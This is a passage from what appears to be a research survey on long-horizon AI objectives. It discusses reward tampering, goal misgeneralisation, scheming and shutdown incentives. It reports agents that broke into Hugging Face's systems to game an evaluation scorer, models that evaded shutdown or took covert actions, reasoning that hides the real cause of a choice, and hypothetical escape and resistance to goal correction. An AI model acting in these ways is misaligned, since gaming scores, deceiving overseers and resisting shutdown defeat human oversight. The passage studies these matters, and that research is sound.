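A planner with only one level fails for two reasons. First, some tasks require a detour. A robot arm may have to make the scene look less like the goal picture before it can place a cup, and a planner that scores plans by how closely the scene resembles that picture can get stuck before the detour. Second, on longer tasks, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Five possible actions at each of ten steps give about 9.8 million sequences. If an upper planner instead chooses two large actions, each from five possibilities, and a lower planner works out five steps for each, they consider only 25 + 3,125 + 3,125 = 6,275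 sequences.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm, moving a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot arm, moving a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm, opening or closing a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulated block-pushing, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Simulated block-pushing, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Simulated maze, goal 13 to 16 squares away | 44% | 83% |

The cup and box results come from 50 trials each, and the drawer results from 35. The advantage of a second level grows with the distance to the goal, but the horizons are short by human standards. For the robot arm, the upper world model learned from segments of at most four seconds.

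*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, lets each level learn its own kind of summary, whereas HWM uses the same kind at both levels. In a simulated maze where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, using three levels instead of one raised success from 18 to 73 per cent and took less computation. A three-level HWM planner succeeded only a little over half as often. A fourth level didn't help, and on the block-pushing task even a third made the planner worse, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to train that level well.

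In the maze, the upper levels kept information about the robot's position but lost most of the detail about its legs. In another environment, they kept the agent's position but lost that of a distracting object that occasionally jumped at random. Zhang and colleagues explain that training encourages each level to keep what it can predict over its own time span.

That works well when the goal is a place, but people may care about things that are hard to predict. A tutoring agent trained this way might track the student's progress at its upper level but discard their moments of distress, because moods change too quickly to predict weeks ahead. A plan chosen at that level would not account for the distress, however much the student minded it. The maze experiments cannot show how serious this problem would be, because nothing the upper levels discarded mattered to the goal.

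Both planners choose actions by distance from a goal picture, and they lack the fixed intrinsic cost and trained critic of LeCun's design. No picture can show that a student can solve unfamiliar problems alone. *FF-JEPA* (2026) learns subgoals from recorded demonstrations instead of using goal pictures, though it reports only preliminary results on block-pushing. Its objective then depends on what the demonstrators did, which raises the earlier problem of inferring goals from behaviour.

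A planner can also choose badly because it considers too many plans. Suppose one lesson plan is worth 3, and the world model predicts this correctly. All the other plans are worth 0, but the model's prediction for each contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner considers 100 worthless plans, there is a 13 per cent chance that the model rates at least one of them above the good plan. If it considers 10,000, this is almost certain. More search then leads to worse choices, because it finds the plans that the model overrates most.

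Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the search close to familiar actions. HWM does this to some extent by using the large actions from training to bound its upper-level search. Frequent replanning also helps a robot arm, because the arm can detect within a moment that the cup has not moved. It helps a tutor much less if the first clear evidence of a bad plan is an exam in the spring.

### Scoring histories instead of collecting reward

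Giving an agent a stated objective can also remove a reason for it to tamper with its reward. In *Learning What to Value*, a paper from 2011, Daniel Dewey considered an agent whose aim is to maximise the reward it receives. If that agent can take control of the reward signal, doing so may be its best plan. Dewey proposed giving the agent a utility function U that scores whole histories of interaction. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

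Σ P(h | past, a) U(h),

where the sum runs over the possible histories h. U is the function the agent has now, and the agent applies it to each future it predicts, including futures in which somebody has changed the reward signal.

Suppose a tutor can either teach the student or alter the gradebook.

| Plan | Problems the student can solve | Score in the gradebook |
|---|---|---|
| Teach | 8 | 8 |
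| Alter the gradebook | 2 | 10 |

An agent that maximises a reward based on the gradebook alters the gradebook. An agent whose U counts the problems the student can solve also predicts that altering the gradebook would yield a 10, but it gives that 10 no weight, so it teaches the student.

U scores the whole history at once, so it can also express goals such as "keep doing whatever you did first", which a Markov reward can express only with added memory. It still depends on someone being able to rank the histories.

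But a tutor never directly observes what a student can solve. If U scores the agent's observations, the agent can raise its utility by controlling what it observes. Ring and Orseau illustrated this in 2011 with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own sensory inputs. Bill Hibbard responded in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) with an agent that first infers a model of the environment from its history, then computes utility from the state of the modelled environment. If such a tutor altered the gradebook, its model would include the alteration and still contain a student who can solve only two problems.

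This removes the incentive for self-deception only if the model is accurate and U refers to the right part of it. A designer who writes U before the agent has learned its model must describe "the student can solve problems" in a way that will match something in that model. Hibbard accepted that this requires assumptions about the environment, so the method will not work in every environment.

He also argued that such an agent would normally not choose to change its utility function. The agent would judge the change by its present function, and a later self with different goals would usually achieve less by that standard. This protects the objective from change whether it is good or bad. If developers forgot to include the student's well-being and later tried to add it, the agent would have a reason to resist.

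Dewey's paper describes a partial remedy, in which the agent starts out uncertain about which utility function is right and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. It can then treat a correction from its developers as information. But somebody has to specify what counts as evidence for a utility function, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation cannot replace this kind of normative assumption.

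### Byrnes's proposals for model-based agents

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future AI systems that learn as the brain does, has examined how to give a goal to an agent that learns both its world model and its values. He expects such an agent to judge each plan it thinks of with a learned value function, much like LeCun's critic. Reward updates this function only after the agent has acted. If the agent thinks of a plan to copy itself out of a laboratory and its current value function rates the plan highly, a negative reward will come too late to prevent the escape.

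In 2023, Byrnes proposed editing the values directly. Developers would let the agent learn about the world, find the pattern of activity that represents a concept such as "human flourishing", and give that concept a very high value. The agent would then favour plans to the extent that they matched the concept. Byrnes compares this to making someone love the moon. That person would reject a plan to tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and believe it was the moon, because they would judge the plan by their present love of the real one. Hibbard's argument about self-deception has the same form.

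Byrnes called this plan mediocre and has since become more pessimistic about it. Developers might raise the value of the wrong concept, such as a person in a video saying the words "human flourishing". An agent probably also has to learn to value useful intermediate steps, such as charging its battery, because working out their connection to flourishing every time would be too slow. It could then pursue those steps at the expense of flourishing. Byrnes hopes the agent would still value flourishing much more than any of them, but he doesn't claim to know that it would.

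The concept's meaning may also change. An agent that learns more about the world, or invents new technology, will meet cases that fit some of the usual associations of "flourishing" and conflict with others. People in that position can consult their moral feelings, which the agent may lack. If developers keep updating the agent's values from reward, the agent fits the reward's flaws ever more closely, but if they stop, its values depend on a concept whose meaning can drift. Byrnes has suggested stopping some updates and allowing others, but says he has no general solution.

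Some critics think Byrnes underestimates current language models, which often extend human moral judgments sensibly to strange situations. Byrnes answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these situations are not new to the models. He also expects future systems to be shaped more by reinforcement learning and less by imitating human writing, and much of the disagreement depends on that forecast.

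Byrnes's other main approach keeps reward but bases it partly on what the agent is thinking. A reward that depends only on visible behaviour can punish only the lies that somebody detects, so the agent may learn to avoid detection. Human compassion, by contrast, can make people feel bad about harm that nobody else will discover. Byrnes hopes to find out how the brain produces this feeling and to design a reward that does something similar, but he has not yet specified a reward function that would work.

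### Dividing a distant end into subgoals

A long task is easier to learn if the agent can treat a group of steps as one decision. The standard way to do this is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A tutor's option for teaching factorisation might start once the student can multiply brackets, follow a sequence of explanations and exercises, and end when the student solves three problems unaided.

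If option o starts in state s and runs for k steps until it reaches state s′, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)].

Suppose the agent in the earlier example can choose "wait for the 3" as a single option. With a simple learning method that updates one step at a time, the agent would otherwise have to repeat the wait about ten times before its estimate for the first step reflected the 3, but with the option it needs only one repetition. The option makes the agent learn faster but doesn't make it more patient, because the 3 still arrives ten steps later and the agent discounts it just as heavily.

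Feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993, divides the work between managers and workers. A manager sets a task and rewards the worker for completing it, even if this doesn't help with the manager's own task. The worker doesn't need to know what the task is for. In 2017, Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind built a version with neural networks. Its manager learns from the game's reward and sets a direction of change every few steps, and the worker earns extra reward for moving the game in that direction.

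Rewarding the worker for reaching a subgoal turns a means into an end. If a manager asks for ten correct answers, a worker can earn its reward by telling the student what to write. Marklund and colleagues' three-state example showed how badly an agent can do when it is rewarded for an intermediate goal at every step. A feudal manager can guard against this by withdrawing a subgoal that isn't working. The two-level robot planner has a similar safeguard, since its lower level pursues a predicted state only until the next round of planning. But a manager can notice that a subgoal is failing only if it receives good information about the end, so a manager that sees quiz scores but never the spring exam will keep asking for correct answers.

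*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hierarchical Preference Learning, which uses a hierarchy to decide which parts of a language-model agent's long task deserve credit. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely, relative to a reference model, without fitting a separate reward function. On long tasks, comparing whole attempts gives a stable signal but doesn't show which part caused the success. Developers can get a more specific signal by comparing single steps, but it is noisier and may miss actions that are useful only in combination.

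The method adds comparisons of action groups, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking an apple:

1. A language model learns to imitate expert solutions, and the resulting agent serves as the reference model.
2. GPT-4o divides each expert solution into groups of actions that serve one subtask.
3. At the start of each group, the reference model produces an alternative group of the same length.
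4. The reference model completes the task five times from the end of each group, and the average final reward becomes the group's score.
5. Training begins with short groups whose scores differ widely, then adds longer and closer comparisons. It also uses comparisons of whole attempts and of single decisions.

The researchers tested the method on simulated household tasks, online shopping and database queries. The table gives average scores for a model with 7 billion parameters.

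| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.9 |
| Comparisons of whole attempts | 63.5 |
| Comparisons at single steps | 63.8 |
| Hierarchical, groups of three steps | 66.3 |
| Hierarchical, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 |

Most of the gain came from simply grouping actions, since arbitrary groups of three did nearly as well as meaningful ones. Success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 78 per cent with single-step training to 84 per cent with grouping, but success at shopping rose only from 33.7 to 35.2 per cent.

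A group's score is a forecast of how the task will end, as in several earlier methods. Here the scores help select and order the comparisons, and the agent never adds them up as rewards, so it cannot gain by repeating a promising subtask. Each score is imprecise because it is estimated from only five completions. If the true chance of success is one half, the standard error is about 22 percentage points.

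Gao and colleagues could work back from a final reward because each benchmark supplied one at the end of every attempt. Their method divides up credit for that result but cannot determine whether it was the right result to want. For example, a shopping agent could learn to find exactly what a customer asked for, and the customer might still regret buying it.

### Objectives written in words

Developers of language models can write an objective in ordinary language instead of using a goal picture or a formula. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document of this kind, which it calls a constitution, for its model Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn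 to write it, so relying on Claude can be fine, but it may not be if they have said they want to improve their skills. By that standard, Claude should hesitate to give the algebra student a finished solution if the student has mentioned the goal for the spring.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or adopt goals beyond those their instructions imply. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section meant to discourage behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional dependence. An example in the first edition, from 2024, closely resembles the algebra case. A developer tells the model to tutor mathematics by giving hints instead of answers, and a student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because the developer's instructions rank above the user's. This may well serve the student's considered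 goal, but the rule would apply equally if the developer had chosen a worse policy.

Both documents leave a lot to judgment. They don't specify how much discomfort tonight is worth a given gain in the spring, or how sure a model should be about a user's deeper wishes before acting on them. Words can describe many goals that a formula would miss, but a model has to interpret the words, and two models could follow the same sentence in different ways.

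A written objective also has no effect unless training or prompting makes the model use it. OpenAI described one training method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024:

1. A model reads a request together with the relevant written policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers keep the best ones.
3. The developers train the model on this reasoning and these answers with the policy removed from the request, so it has to recall the policy itself.
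4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge finds consistent with the policy. The judge doesn't see the reasoning, so that training does not reward the model for writing deceptive reasoning.

LeCun's planner would compute its cost every time it made a choice. A model trained by deliberative alignment has instead learned a tendency to recall a text and apply it. The last step of that training also uses reward, so the adoption gap can return. The model might learn what the judge usually accepts instead of the policy.

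OpenAI's first tests covered requests for harmful information and attempts to trick the model into providing it. Its o1 model resisted these attempts better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported a harder test. They trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short set of principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training cases, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

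Part of that fall may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. They mentioned this more often in their reasoning after training, and when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common. The results are good evidence that training on a written policy can change behaviour in new situations, but weaker evidence that the models had adopted its principles. Neither set of tests measured whether the models served people's long-term ends. Honesty and the refusal of a harmful request are also easier to judge immediately than a student's progress over several months.

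A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which objective it acted on, because a model can write one reason and choose for another. A tutor might write "the student wants to solve these alone by the spring, so I will give a hint", but choose the hint for some other reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Written reasoning is probably more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it. Deciding whether to give a student a hint or a solution is easy enough that a model could choose first and write the reason afterwards.

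## Does an agent trained on long horizons come to pursue long-term ends?

Suppose developers can measure what the algebra student achieves by the spring, and they train a tutor over episodes that last a whole school year. The reward now arrives after the consequences, and the discount factor γ is high enough for the spring results to affect what the tutor learns. The tutor could still learn to pursue something that was only correlated with good results during training. A tutor that does adopt the intended end poses a different danger, because agents with long-term ends often gain by staying in operation and keeping their options open.

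### When several goals earn the same reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

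The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to collect it anywhere.

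Variety worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the training positions covered quite a large area. Developers also have to know what to vary. Quiz scores, hours of practice and a good mood can all accompany a student's progress, and a tutor might learn to pursue any of them unless its training included students for whom they did not accompany progress.

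In another of the experiments, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Marklund and colleagues showed that a faulty reward can make an agent treat a means as an end, and in this experiment the same thing happened with a correct reward.

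A trained agent may not have one unified goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move in a direction, while the critic, which predicts later reward, had learned to associate reward with a location. These were small networks playing simple games, and more than one description can fit their behaviour, but they show that an adoption gap can occur even when the reward is correct.

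### Does the agent pursue the reward itself?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent seeks reward. The training process uses reward to change the network, strengthening whatever computations led to a rewarded action, and the agent need not represent reward at all. If an AI tutor earns a reward after a student solves a problem, training may strengthen its attention to the student's mistakes, but it does not strengthen a plan to alter the gradebook if the tutor has never tried one. The CoinRun agent fits this account, since it ran past the only source of reward in the level.

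Turner's argument shows that reward does not automatically become a model's goal, but it leaves open whether it sometimes does. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sets out the case that it will in very capable models. If a model understands how developers train it, pursuing any other goal will sometimes earn less reward than pursuing reward directly, and each time this happens, training pushes the model towards pursuing reward. Kokotajlo also gives the objections that people do not usually become obsessed with reinforcement itself, and that graders may be accurate enough that pursuing reward rarely conflicts with following the developers' instructions.

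*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests models for reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Observation alone rarely reveals reward-seeking, because a model that pursues the task and one that pursues the grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

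Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often two unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise.

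| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On average across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version that had learned to exploit faulty tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

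This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about reward. It comes from coding environments and versions of o3 without safety training, so it doesn't establish how released chatbots behave. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, for example to stop developers from changing its goals. A tutor with either motive might teach well all year. But if it believed the grader checked only quiz scores, even the school's sincere concern for the spring would have little influence on it.

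An incident in July 2026 provides less controlled evidence. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score.

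That behaviour fits a goal tied to the score better than a goal of doing the assigned work, but it is limited evidence about what training instils. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the impossible tasks gave them an unusually strong reason to look for ways to cheat. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though it considered them often unreliable.

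Some agents also cooperated by running experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for others. An agent concerned only with its own score would not normally do this, although some of these agents believed they could no longer pass.

### Keeping a goal through a long task

An agent can also start with the instructed goal and depart from it over time, a tendency that *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) calls goal drift. The researchers tested for it when agents faced competing goals and when they had pursued another goal as a means. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure.

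They attribute this partly to pattern-matching. A language-model agent reads the record of its earlier actions before choosing the next one, and as the record grows, the agent becomes more likely to continue the patterns in it. A tutoring agent told to spend two weeks on quiz practice, as preparation for harder problems, might therefore keep giving quizzes after the two weeks are over. This drift would come from the record, since the network has not been retrained.

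Newer agents keep to their goals more reliably in some conditions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) placed them in a simulated stock market with instructions to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, and they mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. A school that replaced its AI tutor mid-year and gave the new one the old conversations could have the same problem.

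Holding a goal steadily is an advantage only if the goal is good. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to hold a goal for long currently limits the harm they could do through deception or manipulation.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

An agent trained on year-long episodes might still come to care about what happens after an episode ends. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how this could happen. It defines an episode roughly as the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise, which may differ from what developers call an episode. For example, a company might call each conversation with an AI tutor an episode, but reward the tutor for what happens over several conversations.

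Training gives no direct pressure towards goals that extend beyond the period the reward covers. Suppose a tutor's reward depends only on a one-hour lesson. It could learn to care about the student's success in that hour or about their success by the spring. When both goals lead to the same action, the reward is the same, so training favours neither. When they conflict, for instance because a frustrating exercise would make the lesson go worse but help the student by the spring, pursuing the longer-term goal brings less reward, so training discourages it.

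That correction may stop working once a model understands how developers train it. A model with a longer-term goal could then choose whatever earns reward during training so that training doesn't change its goal. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1. In many of them, the only reward comes at the end, so with γ at 1 a correct answer earns the same return whether it is long or short. But even a γ of 1 doesn't extend the episode, as in the earlier example of five-step episodes.

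Long episodes may still encourage goals that outlast them. If a tutor's training episodes vary from a week to a year, the goal "help the student from now on" produces good results in all of them. A goal that ends with the episode must also specify when to stop, which may make it harder to learn. The CoinRun agent's training left a similar ambiguity, about position rather than time. Long episodes also give an agent practice in planning and acquiring resources, which are useful for goals of any length.

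Developers can try to correct this by offering the agent chances to trade reward during the episode for a benefit after it, and penalising the agent when it accepts. This tests the cases in which the two goals differ, but a model that recognised the test could refuse the offer. Carlsmith notes that even a model concerned only with reward in the current episode might deceive its developers or try to escape their control to get it, especially if the episode is long.

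Short episodes may also instil a long-term goal if the reward depends on a judgment about later events. For example, a teacher might read the tutor's lesson plan at the end of an hour-long episode and reward it according to how much they expect it to help by the spring, months later. Training can then favour a tutor that cares about the spring, because caring about it is a good way to earn the reward. A tutor that learned to propose whatever the teacher approves would do equally well, and the rewards alone do not determine which goal an agent will learn. MONA, which limits trained foresight to a single step, relies on rewards of this sort.

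Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25 per cent that a model would scheme if developers trained it by standard methods on varied long-horizon tasks and it was goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than humans. His reasons for doubt included the extra reasoning that scheming requires, which could lower a model's performance, and the possibility that training would keep changing the model's goals however well it performed. He also thought developers might reduce the risk by training on shorter tasks. The o3 results do not confirm his estimate, because Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether the models sought approval as a means to later power.

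### Why a long view favours keeping options open

Suppose the tutor does choose actions by their long-term results. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, when γ is close to 1, the best policies for most reward functions keep a wide range of options available. These policies tend to avoid shutdown because an agent that is switched off has no options left.

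A small example shows the role of γ. An agent can stop, which puts it in an "off" state forever, or continue into a corridor. From the corridor, it can enter any of three rooms and stay there. The corridor gives a reward of 0. The off state and the three rooms give 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order. If the off state gives r and the best room gives m, the returns are

stop: r/(1 − γ)

continue: γm/(1 − γ).

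The agent therefore continues if γm is greater than r.

| Reward per step when off | Best room | The agent continues if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | never |

Each row covers a quarter of the possible arrangements. With γ at 0.2, the agent stops in all of them. With γ at 0.6, it continues in half, and with γ at 0.9, in three quarters. If there were 99 rooms and the rewards ran from 1 to 100, an agent with γ above 0.99 would avoid the off state in 99 per cent of arrangements. None of these reward functions includes a term for survival. Continuing is usually better because it leads to more places, which probably include the best one.

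The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent knows perfectly. It also requires a symmetry between the options, in which every outcome available after stopping has a counterpart among those available after continuing. "Most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. Developers choose rewards deliberately rather than by shuffling them, and they could make the off state the best one whenever somebody asks the agent to stop.

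The theorem also describes optimal policies, but trained agents are not optimal. The CoinRun agent was far from optimal for its training reward once the coin moved. Turner and Tadepalli answered part of this criticism in 2022 by extending the result to many other decision-makers, provided that changing some parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. Whether training produces agents that seek power then depends on which goals it tends to produce.

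Krakovna and Kramár (2023) addressed that question, and Thorstad examines their work in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Krakovna and Kramár assume that training makes an agent behave optimally in the states it visits, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with this behaviour. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. For any learned reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the off state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives another, equally likely function. If γ is high enough, the swap makes shutting down the worse choice. In the example above, swapping an off reward of 4 with a room's reward of 3 has this effect once γ exceeds 0.75. Each additional state that the agent can keep returning to allows another swap, so the share of reward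 functions that favour shutdown shrinks.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all possible goals are equally likely, and gives a good reason. Trained models learn general features, such as what counts as theft, so an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. But the CoinRun agent also generalised from a feature of its training, and it was the wrong one, so Thorstad's point does not guarantee that a model will generalise towards accepting shutdown.

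Experiments with current models give mixed evidence. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models evaded shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to comply to the instruction. Many of these models were probably trying to finish the assigned problems, which requires no goal beyond the task.

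### Deadlines, targets and indifference to shutdown

One way to limit the danger is a bounded horizon, a date after which outcomes no longer count. A tutor whose objective ends with an exam in June has no reason to secure resources for the next decade, but it may have good reason to remain in operation until June. In the example with three rooms, suppose the agent sums its rewards over T steps without discounting. Stopping earns rT, and continuing earns m(T − 1), because the corridor takes one step. When T is 2, continuing is better only if the off state gives 1. When T is 5, continuing is better in three quarters of the arrangements, the same share as with an endless horizon.

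A deadline therefore removes the incentive to avoid shutdown only if it comes before the agent would benefit from avoiding shutdown. It also makes the agent ignore everything that happens afterwards. The tutor might push the student so hard before the exam that the student gives up mathematics once it is over. The deadline is also part of the training objective, so the agent may not learn it.

Aspiration-based agents aim for "enough" instead of as much as possible. Developers give such an agent a target for the expected total of some measure, for example 20 newly mastered problems by the end of term. This differs from asking for at least 20, which the agent could satisfy by maximising. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each option:

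- A gentle course would produce between 10 and 15.
- An intensive course would produce between 25 and 30.
- A mixed course would produce between 12 and 28.

The range of the mixed course contains 20, so the agent can choose it and keep 20 as its target. If only the other two were available, it would choose between them at random with equal probability, then aim for 15 in the gentle course or 25 in the intensive one, which again averages 20. At each later step, it recalculates the ranges and adjusts its target to fit what has happened. If its world model is correct and 20 was achievable at the start, the expected total is exactly 20.

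The tutor could reach the same average by maximising with some probability and minimising otherwise, which would be a terrible way to teach. The agent's designers therefore prefer moderate options at each step. They also need further criteria for safety, since an agent could hit the target by unacceptable means. A modest target also doesn't make an agent indifferent to being switched off, because a tutor that has to reach 20 problems can't do so if it is shut down at 12.

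In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent does not mind having interfered with the button. Thorstad objects that a person's request to stop gives the agent reason to think that continuing may be harmful, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer not to defy them.

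In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A tutor trained this way would prefer a year in which the student learns a lot to a year in which they learn little, but would have no preference between a good year and a good week. Making the year slightly better would not change this, just as a small bonus may not sway a person who cannot compare two careers. They argue that such an agent plausibly won't spend resources to make one length more likely than another, and so won't resist shutdown.

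To train such agents, the researchers reduce the reward each time an agent repeats a trajectory length. In a simplified version, an agent chooses between short and long trajectories, and its reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier trajectory of the same length. After three short trajectories and one long one, another short trajectory earns 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of its full reward, while a long one earns 90 per cent. The reward also measures the agent's performance against the best possible for that length, so long trajectories have no built-in advantage. The agent does best by mixing the lengths evenly and performing well in each.

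Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this reward on agents that collect coins in grid worlds and on language models. They scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is highest when an agent chooses every available length equally often. Usefulness is the share of the possible coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run:

Usefulness = Σ P(length l) × (expected coins in runs of length l)/(most coins expected in l steps).

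*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the grid-world agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on Usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The paper also tested the language models in situations unlike their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
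|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

The drop is large for situations that the training did not include. But people could not rely on a model to stop if it still has a 0.30 probability of paying to influence its shutdown. Experiments with coins and prompts about costs also don't test whether the method would work on an agent with strong long-term goals.

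Thorstad mainly objects that the method makes agents less capable. Suppose a short run offers one coin, and pressing a button extends the run so that the agent can collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have perfect Usefulness because the measure only compares runs of equal length. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. The higher Usefulness scores therefore don't answer Thorstad's objection, and by his account, Cullen and colleagues accept that the measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

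How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. A length-indifferent tutor could teach as well as possible in whatever time it had. If it ran until the spring, it would prefer the student to do well. But if its lessons were set to end in December, it would not prefer to continue, even if the student needed three more months and nobody objected. The school or the student would have to extend the lessons.

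## How can long-horizon choice be tested?

A school with a new AI tutor would want to know in September whether the tutor gives any weight to outcomes in the spring. Researchers have looked for tests that don't take a school year, mostly by borrowing from economics and psychology. They offer a model a small reward soon or a larger one later and record its choice. Some tests present the choice as a single question, while in others an agent has to wait many steps for the larger reward and can take the smaller one at any time.

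### Asking which payment a model prefers

A typical battery of questions offers 1,000 dollars now or a later sum of between 500 and 30,000 dollars, with delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, researchers find the later sum that the model accepts half the time. If that sum is 2,000 dollars for a one-year delay, the model discounts a dollar a year away to 50 cents now. Plotting these discounted values against delay gives a discount curve. GPT-4o's answers to a similar battery followed a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly, much as people's answers do. Researchers may leave out models whose answers produce no consistent curve, in which case the results describe only the models that do produce one.

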